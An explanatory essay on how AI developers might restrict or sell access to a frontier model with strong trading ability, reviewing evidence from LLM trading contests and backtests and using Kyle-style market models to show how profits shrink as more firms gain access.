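# Who gets access to an AI model that could move financial markets, and who decides

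## What has to be decided, and who could decide it?

The companies that train the most capable AI models also choose who may use them. During 2026, several of them began giving their strongest models to selected customers first, or keeping them for their own staff, instead of offering them to everyone at once. They mostly cited hacking and safety as reasons. The choice is more acute for a model that trades well in financial markets, because it would be worth most to a customer whose competitors did not have it, and much of that customer's profit would come from whoever took the other side of its trades.

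Suppose a developer (the company that trains a model and controls access to it) has a new general-purpose model ready for sale. Nobody designed it to trade, but in testing the staff find that it trades far better than their customers can without it. They believe rival developers are about six months behind. What should happen to the model, and should the developer be the one to decide?

Six months is the low end of an estimate Anthropic gave in April 2026, when it held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skill. The company expected others to release something similar in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The trading skill is the speculative part, since most of the models in the public contests that Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* described in May 2026 lost money.

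### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "general-purpose" as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. So the developer in the example has one model that can do many things, including trade, and no separate trading program to withhold. It might be able to restrict one skill. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Trading looks harder to restrict than hacking, since reading a company's earnings report closely is ordinary office work and also a way to make money on its shares.

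A trading edge is the ability to earn more than the market pays for the risk taken, after costs. Profit alone does not show one. Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) followed Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania who taught Anthropic's model Claude to trade in his style. His agent gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained roughly 4.5%. But Nesler had repeatedly pushed the agent towards riskier trades, and a riskier portfolio ought to gain more in a month when the market rises. (It ought to lose more in a bad month, and 30 days did not include one.)

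Nesler had also started the agent on a simulated account with $100,000 of pretend money. Price impact is how far a trader's own buying or selling moves the price, and simulated orders have none. If the model estimates that a $50 share is worth $51, a saver can buy 20 shares at $50 and wait. A fund that wants two million shares has to offer higher prices to attract enough sellers, and if it pays $50.60 on average, it loses 60 cents of the $1 per share it hoped to make. The same forecast is therefore worth less per share to a large trader than to a small one, and there is a limit to how much money anyone can profitably invest using it.

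In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and to more customers later. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release but released it later that year, according to Gizmodo. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot choose who uses it or take it back. In late 2025, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025). If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable as the hypothetical one within a year, whatever had been decided about access to the original.

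### Four things the developer could do

A large hedge fund, a smaller rival fund and an ordinary saver all have something at stake in each option. Hedge funds are investment firms that trade actively for institutions and wealthy clients. The saver's pension is mostly in index funds, which hold the whole market and do not try to beat it.

The developer could sell the model to everyone. The large fund would then have a better tool, but its competitors would have it too and would make many of the same trades. The smaller fund would get the model on the same day but would still lack the large fund's resources. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* argues that data, infrastructure and capital still decide who succeeds in computer-driven investing. The saver could subscribe too, but would probably notice little difference unless the subscription tempted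 them to trade.

The developer could also sell the model to only a few customers. The large fund is the likelier buyer because it can pay more. Its smaller rival would then start losing on trades that used to be roughly even, and hiring better people might not close the gap. It would matter a good deal to the saver whether the pension's managers had access, since managers without the model would tend to get slightly worse prices whenever they bought or sold. Security firms already face a version of this. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how OpenAI's trusted-access programme and a similar scheme then pending at Anthropic let AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Under OpenAI's programme, the company vets customers before giving them a restricted model. A staged release restricts access in the same way temporarily,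 but with a lead of only six months, the restriction could last for most of the period in which the advantage exists.

If the developer sold only to governments, neither fund would gain on the other. The saver might benefit if a regulator used the model to catch market manipulation. But governments also trade (central banks buy bonds and currencies, and some states run large investment funds), and a state fund with the model would be another trader with an advantage over the saver's pension. Existing arrangements are far more limited than government-only sales. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the US government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. Thirty days is about a sixth of the lead in the example.

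The last option, keeping the model inside the company, covers two different policies. The developer might use the model only for its own research and engineering. Anthropic did something close to that with a model it calls Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell. Under a policy like that, the two funds and the saver would see no direct effect until a rival caught up.

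The developer might instead trade with the model for its own profit. The large fund and its small rival would then both face a competitor with a better model than either could buy, and the saver would benefit only as a part-owner of the developer. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, expects AI companies to move this way. He puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, and argues that a developer could earn more by using a model than by renting it out, because an edge is worth less in total as more firms hold it. His evidence that this has begun is thin. He mentions a rumour that the AI start-up SSI trades internally, and when a reader asked for the source, he linked to a social-media post.

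Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* made a related argument about software in July 2026. It said that a developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its top model and build products that its customers cannot match. The article also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who rejected the idea, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

As of early December 2026, no developer has announced that it restricted a frontier model because of its trading ability, and no such case appears to have reached the news. Google did withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September, but over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models internal, also on safety grounds, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic,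 OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The closest case in finance is Qraft, an investment firm that builds its own AI tools and runs exchange-traded funds. It did not intend to offer its technology to an unlimited number of users, according to Institutional Investor's *How One Firm Plans to Protect the Edge Investors Get Through AI*. But Qraft is guarding its own methods, so its choice is weak evidence of how a company with millions of general customers would behave.

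The silence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer that withheld a model in order to trade with it would have strong reason to say nothing, while one that withheld a model over hacking would want credit for its caution.

### How a model can move a market

The simplest way an AI model could move a market is through trades made on its advice. The model forecasts that a share will rise, a user buys, and the buying pushes the price towards the forecast. The effect depends on how much money is traded on the advice, so one large fund could move a price further than thousands of small subscribers.

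Those subscribers can move prices too if they act alike, even if each order is small. If a million people ask the same model what to buy and it tends to give them the same answer, their orders arrive on the same side of the market. In a small example of this tendency from the Los Angeles Times article, Nesler's agent, when left alone, kept drifting back to big, familiar companies, the consensus choice in the financial writing used to train such models. Different models may diverge more. Bloomberg reported that in a trading contest, xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. If so, the danger of everyone making the same trade would depend on how many people use the same model, which access decisions directly affect.

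News of a model's release can also move prices, even if no one trades on the model's advice. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic launched plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that reads files and drafts documents for office workers. The 11 plug-ins covered fields including law, finance and sales, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, closed down 15.83%, its largest one-day fall on record, and LegalZoom closed down 19.68% (CNN, 2026). The British firm RELX, which owns the legal and data business LexisNexis, fell 14%. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) later called the episode a trillion-dollar sell-off.

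It is uncertain how much of that the plug-ins caused. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) described a decline that was already under way, and its figures imply that Thomson Reuters had lost close to a fifth of its value that year before that Tuesday. Some analysts thought the reaction was overdone. CNN cited the chipmaker Nvidia as a precedent. It lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap models in early 2025, but briefly became the first $5 trillion company that October.

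Investors sold those shares because they feared that Claude would compete with the companies, not because of its skill at trading. Any strong release can have this effect, regardless of how well the model trades. Whether staff who know the launch date may trade on it is a separate legal question, and the answer does not depend on who gets the model afterwards. The choice among the four options mainly affects advice and imitation, so the discussion from here on leaves release news aside.

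### Who could decide

A few managers at the developer get the first say, because they set the launch date, the price and the customer list. According to Angelo, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an interviewer in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in the industry, and spoke of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies. The board of directors can ordinarily replace the managers. Investors supply the money and might press for the most profitable option; by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

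A government can ask a company to limit access to a model, or order it to. Fortune reported that OpenAI began one release in June 2026 with a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

Financial regulators approach the question through the firms that use AI models. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers and investment advisers to have policies against the misuse of material non-public information, meaning information that would matter to investors and has not been made public. Mondaq's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* explains that this duty also covers a firm's AI tools, but describes no matching duty on the developer that sells the model. Courts might have to settle what these rules mean for AI, but as of July 2026 no reported case had dealt with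 insider trading by or through an AI model.

A rival developer could also widen access without anyone's permission. If it published an open-weight model that traded equally well, the funds and the saver could all download it, and the first developer could no longer control who had access to that capability by choosing its customers.

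## How well can AI models trade today?

No public test has yet shown that a general-purpose AI model has a lasting trading edge. But most of the tests used models from late 2025 and early 2026 that their developers have since replaced. Hardly any results exist for the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which might do considerably better.

### Live contests

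The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known live contest, Alpha Arena. In the first season, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Four lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63% of its stake, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. The next season moved to American technology stocks and began on 19 November 2025, according to a prediction-market listing on Struct. Eight models each got $10,000 in each of four two-week contests. One contest offered a variety of signals to trade on, one called for defensive trading, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one involved high leverage (trading with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses). Together the models lost about a third of the money, Bloomberg reported, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

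Bad forecasts probably don't fully explain the losses, because someone who picked technology stocks at random, without borrowing, would not usually lose a third of their money in two weeks. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models mistimed their trades, got the sizes wrong, and traded too often.

Other contests went a little better. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them and found that in every contest at least one model made money, but the median model made money in only two. The median is more useful here because, with several entrants per contest, luck alone would produce some winners.

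Even a real edge would be hard to see in two weeks. If a portfolio of technology stocks moves by 1.5% on a typical day, chance will typically move it by almost 5% over ten trading days. A fund that beat the market by 10% a year, which would be superb, would be ahead by only about 0.4% in that time.

Larger trials have not found an edge either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents running Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. A successor platform ran from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Neither group of agents could predict the direction of prices, and those on the successor platform lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders. The 3,505 accounts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all used one model in a market of 12 tokens over the same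 three weeks. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, the typical result in every task was a loss.

The contests may understate what a professional could do with the same models. Moran told Bloomberg that an agent from one of these arenas should perform better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and can trade more cheaply. Azhang also thinks models need a lot of supporting software and data to have a chance. A hedge fund that bought access to a model would presumably supply both.

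### Tests of judgement

AI models do better on tests that separate the abilities involved in trading than in contests that mix them. The investment firm Elm Wealth has a game in which players see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out, and can then bet for or against American shares and 30-year government bonds. The game has 15 rounds, one for each year from 2008 to 2022. When Elm Wealth first ran it, 120 people with financial training broke even on average, and about one in six went bust.

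In Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), four models played the game ten times, starting each time with a pretend $1 million. Claude finished with $2.6 million on average, ChatGPT with $1.5 million, Grok with slightly less than $1 million and Gemini with about $0.5 million. A stronger version of Claude, Opus 4.7, averaged $3.3 million. Five very successful professional traders had averaged $2.3 million.

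The models were much worse at deciding how much to bet. Elm Wealth had told them to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, yet the basic versions staked between seven and 12 times their wealth on shares in an average round. The stronger version of Gemini gained 8.3% per round on average and still lost almost half its money. This is possible because long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance. Gemini's returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%, so its long-run growth was roughly 0.083 − 0.533²/2, a loss of about 6% per round. But when Elm Wealth told the models to draw on its founders' book about bet sizing, they bet far less, and all four made money.

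The quality of their forecasts is harder to judge because the models had probably read about all 15 days in training. Elm Wealth checked the reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of cheating, but a model might use remembered information without this showing in its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Some of Claude's $3.3 million may therefore have come from memory rather than forecasting.

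The trading firm Optiver gave models the exam it gives its interns. According to Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the models did about as well as the interns on theory, but did worse than Optiver's own traders in a simulation for people with six months' experience. A model would often revise its price correctly after some news, make a trade, and then fail to revise the price again when more news arrived. The models also tended to bet too little when the odds favoured them, whereas in Elm Wealth's game they bet too much.

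Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, tested something closer to an analyst's ordinary work. With the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, it gave models six small tasks, such as judging whether a news article matters to an executive or whether a central bank document points to the next change in interest rates. Leading models got only about half the answers right with a simple prompt, according to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. With instructions from experts, the best frontier model reached 78.2%, just under the 80% the researchers wanted before relying on it. They then further trained an open-weight model, the same Qwen3-235B that the crypto agents used, on examples that Bridgewater's investors had helped correct. It scored 84.7% and cost almost 14 times less to run.

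Thinking Machines sells the training service used here, so it had an interest in the result. If the result holds more widely, though, a fund that could not buy the best frontier model might make up part of the difference with an open-weight model and its own private data. The fund would still have to turn better reading into profitable trades, and none of the six tasks tested that.

### The newest models

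Most of the public evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that, according to the trading firm IMC, the model had "aced their trading-analysis evaluations nearly across the board". The evaluations covered looking up facts, reasoning about concepts, working out why something had happened, and calculating expected value (the average payoff of a bet, weighted by the chance of each outcome). Optiver had found expected value to be one of the weakest areas for the models it tested, so this may be real progress. But Anthropic gave no scores, and analysing a trade correctly in a test is easier than finding one that other firms have missed.

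OpenAI also quoted a customer who saw "a clear step forward in trading intuition evaluations" from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Both developers choose which customers to quote.

An outside test suggests quick progress from a low base. On 1 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, including quantitative trading. The best model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These scores are averages over all the fields, so a model's score could rise a good deal without the model getting any better at trading. The fields also include biology and cybersecurity, where safety filters stopped some models from answering.

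Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 seems to have a published live trading record. Nof1 planned a second season of Alpha Arena with web searches, more data and more time to think, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to lead data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that once AI trading strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

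### Why backtests mislead

Live trials are slow, so researchers often use a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned at past prices. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found returns of over 3,000% from strategies generated by language models, according to WatersTechnology's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the period, the costs and how much money the strategies could have absorbed.

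Lopez-Lira's own research also provides one of the best reasons for caution. In 2026 he and his colleagues showed that language models can recall financial figures and events from the period their training data covers, and that hiding obvious identifiers does not reliably prevent this (reviewed in Zhu and Cai, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*). So a model that appears to predict the crash of March 2020 may be recalling it. In Wang's memory test, the correlation between GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses and the actual moves was 0.69 for 2022. It fell to 0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the period after the model's training data ended.

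The timing of news can make a model's trading look better than it is, even if the model remembers nothing. Companies often publish results just after the market closes, and a careless backtest pairs a headline from 4.05 pm with that day's 4 pm closing price, so the simulated trader acts on the news before it is published. Wang used data from 2026 to test a simple rule that buys a company's stock after it beats forecasts or raises its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but it lost about 0.07% per trade when the test held back each headline until its publication and traded at the next opening price.

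Many backtests also leave out some trading costs. In Wang's benchmark, every order costs at least 0.05%. An agent that replaced its whole portfolio every day would pay that twice a day, once to sell and once to buy, which adds up to about 25% a year. Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many versions of a strategy and reporting the best one. If someone tests 100 worthless prompts, about five will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

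Even a backtest without any of these faults may be profitable only because of the market. Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through a rising market, a falling one and the crash and recovery of 2020. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common styles (such as favouring growth companies or recent winners) accounted for 78% of the return. No run showed a statistically significant profit beyond that. Runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a ranking based on one run of each model would be mostly luck.

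Researchers at Tsinghua University got a similar result with larger models in the Chinese stock market. Five of their ten models beat the index, and the best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. But after the researchers removed the effects of market and style exposure, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive return from choosing stocks, at 0.2%, according to Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks*.

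The best evidence for a real edge comes from another study by Lopez-Lira, with Yuehua Tang. They had GPT models classify news headlines published after the models' training data ended, so memory could not explain the result. The classifications helped to predict later share prices, Zhu and Cai report, especially for smaller companies and for bad news. Both are difficult for a large fund to exploit, because few shares in a small company change hands each day, and to profit from bad news a trader usually has to borrow shares and sell them. The advantage also shrank as more people used the technology.

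Zhu and Cai conclude that the public evidence up to August 2026 does not show any general AI method earning lasting profits after costs, across different market conditions and with substantial sums. They add that this does not show it cannot be done. That caveat seems right, and it applies even more to models released since then.

### When skill moves prices

A model could have a real edge and still be unable to move a market. Traders use a rule of thumb, the square-root rule, to estimate how far an order will move a price:

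price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(size of the order ÷ the day's trading volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price move. If a share has a volatility of 2% and trades $500 million a day, an order for $5 million is 1% of the volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, and multiplying that by the volatility gives a price move of about 0.2%. An order for $50 million, ten times as large, is 10% of the volume and moves the price by about 0.63%, which is only about three times as much. Wang uses this rule to charge simulated traders for their price impact, but the study does not test it. The rule is approximate and is probably less reliable for very large orders.

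The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much money a fund can use to trade on a forecast. If a model correctly forecasts that the same share will rise by 0.5%, a fund that trusts the forecast should keep buying until its own orders have pushed the price up by that much, because any further shares would cost more than they are worth. Under the rule, this happens after the fund has bought about $31 million of shares, or 6.25% of the day's volume. On average it pays 0.33% more than the starting price, which leaves a profit of 0.17%, or about $52,000, before the cost of selling. If the correct forecast is a rise of 1%, the fund can buy $125 million of shares, a quarter of the day's volume, and make about $417,000. Doubling the forecast rise therefore multiplies the profit by eight, if the rule still holds for purchases that large.

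In both cases the fund moves the price all the way to the forecast. A saver with the same forecast and $1,000 would move the price by a few thousandths of a percent. A large fund with a bad model could move it much further, though the fund would tend to lose money.

AI agents seem to trade with little money so far. The broker Robinhood reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by AI agents and held just over $100 million in them, or about $1,000 per account, according to Zhu and Cai. But if every account put half its money into the example share on the same day, their combined $50 million order would move the price by about 0.63%. The same order would move the share price of a giant company with $20 billion in daily trading by only 0.1%, assuming the same volatility. It is unclear how often the users of one model would buy the same thing at the same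 time.

### What a developer would have to measure

The developer's staff, who believe that their new model trades far better than customers can without it, would need a forward test to justify that belief. In a forward test, they fix the model, record each decision before anyone knows the outcome, and leave the record unchanged. Zhu and Cai recommend starting with past data, then moving to live decisions without money, simulated orders, small amounts of real money, and only then larger amounts.

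The test needs many trades. If the model picks the right direction 55% of the time, about 400 independent trades would distinguish it from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. At 52%, it would take about 2,500. Trades made on the same day provide less evidence than trades spread over many days, because shares tend to rise and fall together. A convincing test could easily take three months, which is half of the developer's lead if rivals are six months behind.

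The developer would also have to subtract what the market and common investment styles earned, as Wang did, and repeat the test with several random seeds. But testing the model alone does not show how much it would help a customer. To measure that, the developer could have professional traders work with and without the model, using the data and software they already have. A model with mediocre results on its own might still be very valuable to a fund with good private data, while a fund whose systems already do much of the same work might gain little even from an excellent model.

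The developer would then need to know how profits change as the amount invested grows from, say, $1 million to $1 billion. There is no accepted threshold for when a model can move markets. One reasonable threshold would be that a customer can trade 10% of a day's volume in widely traded shares on the model's advice and still make money. For a share with a volatility of 2%, buying that much costs about 0.42% on average in price impact, so the gains from the model's forecasts would have to clearly exceed that plus the cost of selling. If the developer planned to sell to millions of people, it would also have to estimate how many of them would get the same advice and act on it. Before release, it could test how often the model gives the same advice by asking it the same question many times in different words.

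A developer without a trading desk would probably need a trading firm's help with much of this. Fable 5's launch announcement included IMC's assessment of the model, so IMC had presumably used it before the public could. A thorough test of trading skill would take longer and involve real trades, and the firm that ran it would have a head start on competitors before the developer had decided who should get access.

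## What is the model worth to one firm, and what is left when many have it?

Economists have a standard way to calculate how much of the profit from such a head start disappears as competitors catch up. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) describes a market in which one trader knows what an asset is worth and everyone else has to guess. The trader in the paper is an insider, but the calculation is the same if the knowledge comes from an AI model.

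### One firm knows the value

Kyle's market has an informed firm, noise traders and market makers. The informed firm knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with that value, as a pension fund does when it needs cash to pay pensioners. Market makers are dealers who set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

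The firm and the noise traders first send in their orders without seeing each other's. The market makers then see the total, but not who ordered what, and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value. If the total is a large purchase, the firm may have good news, or the noise traders may happen to be buying. The market makers cannot tell which, so they raise the price, but by less than they would if they knew the firm had good news. Competition among them keeps their average profit at zero.

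Suppose the share starts the day at $50 and its final value typically differs from that by $1, the 2% volatility used in the earlier examples. Suppose too that the noise traders together typically buy or sell a net one million shares. (Both figures are standard deviations.) In equilibrium, the firm buys a million shares for every dollar by which the market undervalues the share. Half of the variance in total orders then comes from the firm's informed trading and half from the noise traders, so the market makers raise the price by 50 cents for every million shares of net buying.

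If the firm knows that the share is worth $51, it buys a million shares, pays $50.50 on average and makes $500,000. It could buy more, but 1.5 million shares would cost about $50.75 each, and the profit would fall to $375,000. Averaged over good and bad news of every size, the profit also comes to $500,000. The general formula is:

expected profit = ½ × value volatility × noise-trading volatility

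Here the value volatility is the $1 and the noise-trading volatility is the million shares.

The noise traders pay all of this. When they happen to buy a million shares more than they sell, they push the price up by 50 cents for no good reason, and so they overpay. They lose $500,000 a day on average, and a saver whose pension fund trades in this market bears a small part of the loss. The firm needs noise traders to hide its orders, because without them the market makers would know that every order came from someone better informed. If noise trading doubled, the firm's profit would double.

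The firm's trading also makes the price more accurate. Someone who sees only the price is half as uncertain about the share's value after the firm trades as before, measured by variance.

### Many firms know the value

Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the formulas for a market in which N firms all know the value and each chooses its own order:

total expected profit = √N/(N+1) × value volatility × noise-trading volatility

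uncertainty left in the price = 1/(N+1) of the original variance

With the same share and the same noise traders, the results are:

| Firms that know the value | Multiplier √N/(N+1) | Total daily profit | Profit per firm | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.47 | $471,000 | $236,000 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.29 | $287,000 | $28,700 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.10 | $99,000 | $990 | 1% |

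When a second firm gets the model, the two firms' combined profit barely falls, but the first firm's profit falls by more than half. With ten firms, each earns about 6% of what a sole owner would.

The firms' total profit falls because they bid up the price against each other. A sole owner stops at a million shares for each dollar of undervaluation because buying more would raise the price of all the shares it buys. When ten firms know the value, a firm that buys more shifts most of that cost to the other nine, so each buys more than would be best for the group. Together they buy about 3.2 million shares for each dollar of undervaluation, which raises the price by 91 cents and leaves them a profit of 9 cents a share.

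The price becomes more accurate for the same reason. The noise traders also lose less, because their total loss always equals the firms' total profit. In this market, the saver is much better off if a hundred firms have the AI model than if only one does. The saver would lose even less if no firm had it, but prices would then contain none of the information.

No AI model will know closing values exactly. Dridi and Germain's formula implies that a single firm's profit is proportional to the correlation between its forecast and the outcome. A correlation of 0.1 would probably be excellent for daily share prices, and it would earn a sole owner $50,000 a day on this share. If the model did as well on 100 similar shares, the owner would earn about $625 million before costs over 125 trading days, which is roughly the six-month lead in the original example. Ten firms with identical forecasts would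 earn about $36 million each in that time, and a hundred firms would earn about $1.2 million each. I would not put much weight on the dollar amounts, since I assumed the correlation and the number of shares, but the ratios between them follow from the formula.

Those ratios assume that every firm makes the same mistakes. If each firm combines the model with its own data and analysts, their mistakes may differ, and competition then reduces their combined profit by less. Suppose each forecast has an error as large as the uncertainty about the share's value. By Dridi and Germain's formula, a single firm would earn $354,000 a day. Ten firms with identical errors would earn $203,000 between them, but ten with independent errors would earn $344,000, almost as much as the single firm. Three firms with independent errors would earn the highest total, $408,000. When errors are independent, the firms'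 trades are less similar, so the price reveals less of what they know.

*Alternative data market regulation* (Lukyantseva, 2020) uses a similar set-up to study a seller of data whose customers differ in how well they interpret it. Without regulation, the seller profits most by offering its best data only to the most skilled funds. The noise traders can then lose more than they would to a single insider. So the saver's position may get worse as the number of firms with access goes from one to three, and improve only after that.

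Another exception arises when informed traders are sufficiently unsure how much noise trading there is. Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025) found, in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, that a single trader can then earn more under competition than the whole group would by colluding.

### Whom would a seller choose?

If all customers would get the same forecasts, a seller who wanted the most money would start with one firm. In the perfect-knowledge example, adding a second firm would cost the first $264,000 a day and earn the second only $236,000, so the first would pay more to keep the second out than the second would pay to get in.

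Funds already make exclusive deals for data. Lukyantseva quotes a 2017 *Financial Times* report on a talk by Matthew Granade, then chief market intelligence officer at the investment firm Point72. The firm was studying 80 million credit card transactions a day. When a student asked how the data could help if everyone had it, Granade replied that "you can arrange deals where you are the only ones who get it."

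The economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer worked out much of the theory of selling information to traders. According to Lukyantseva's summary, *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988) mainly shows that the seller should sell to one buyer, or trade on the information instead of selling it, if buyers do not mind risk and would all receive the same signal. If buyers dislike risk, the seller should sell to several. A cautious fund will not bet heavily on one share even when it has a good forecast, so a seller with only one such customer misses some of the possible profit. Several customers can each take a smaller bet and still buy more in total.

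A seller can also make its information less precise. *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information* (Cespa, 2007) describes an earlier model by Admati and Pfleiderer in which the seller knows the share's exact value and has a very large number of risk-averse customers. If the seller told them all the exact value, their trading would push the price to that value and the information would be worthless. The seller earns more by giving each customer an estimate with its own random error. At the most profitable level of precision, the price is exactly as accurate as it would be with one insider, and the noise traders lose the same amount.

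Cespa's fee formula implies, however, that the seller collects at most half of what the noise traders lose, because its customers want compensation for the risk they take. In the example, the fees would total at most $250,000 a day, while a developer that did not mind risk could make $500,000 a day by trading for itself.

In *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, García and Sangiorgi (2011) found that a seller should always choose one of two extremes, either selling very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or selling the most precise information it can to a small number. The first option, which they compare to newsletters and rumours, is better when the benefit of spreading risk over many customers outweighs the harm from competition among them. In an earlier version (2007), they found that this happens when there is a lot of noise trading relative to how much risk customers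 will bear. A developer would therefore lean towards an exclusive sale if its likely buyers were a few large, well-funded hedge funds, and towards selling imprecise information widely if they were thousands of cautious individuals in a market full of noise trading.

An AI developer fits this theory imperfectly. The theory assumes that the seller can make its information as imprecise as it likes, which would be hard with a skill so close to ordinary office work. Lukyantseva's version also assumes that buyers cannot resell what they buy, but a fund with access to a powerful model could sell its forecasts to others unless the contract forbade it and the developer could enforce that ban.

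Exclusive access is even harder to sell when the seller can later offer something better. Cespa compares information to a durable good, such as a car. Once a seller has sold one signal, it is tempted to sell a better one that makes the first partly obsolete. In Cespa's two-period market, the seller therefore starts with poorer information and improves it later. AI developers release new models often, so a hedge fund that paid for exclusive access in January would want to know what its competitors could buy in April. A developer that used its model to trade for itself, instead of selling access, would not have this problem.

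The developer could also sell the results of its trading instead of the forecasts. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares selling a signal with selling shares in a fund that trades on it. A direct sale can let the seller charge customers more of what the signal is worth to them, while a fund gives the seller more control over how much anyone trades on it. A fund would also let an AI developer keep the model in-house while outsiders supply the capital and bear the risk.

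Most uses of a general-purpose model are unlike trading. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi) studies a seller whose customers compete with each other. When each customer wants to do more of something because its competitors are doing more of it, the seller does best by giving its most accurate information to everyone. In Kyle's market, by contrast, when one informed firm buys more, the others want to buy less. A developer that could separate trading from other uses could therefore have good commercial reasons to sell its model to many firms for most work but to only a few for trading.

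### The case for keeping it secret

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the argument much more bluntly in March 2026. He wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money quickly from a superhuman AI. The first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", according to gentic.news' *The First AGI Would Be a Secret Weapon for Financial Markets* (2026).

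Kyle's model supports the part about trading alone, since a sole owner earns more than any larger group with the same information. It also gives a reason for secrecy. Market makers decide how far to move the price by judging how well informed their customers are. Suppose they think the best forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, but a new AI model has secretly reached 0.2. If they knew this, the owner would make $100,000 a day on the example share. Because they don't, the owner's orders move the price only half as far as they should, and the owner makes $200,000 a day.

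But the market makers, who used to break even, now lose about $150,000 a day on that one share. Setting prices is their job, so they would probably notice soon, and they could start charging more without knowing about the AI model.

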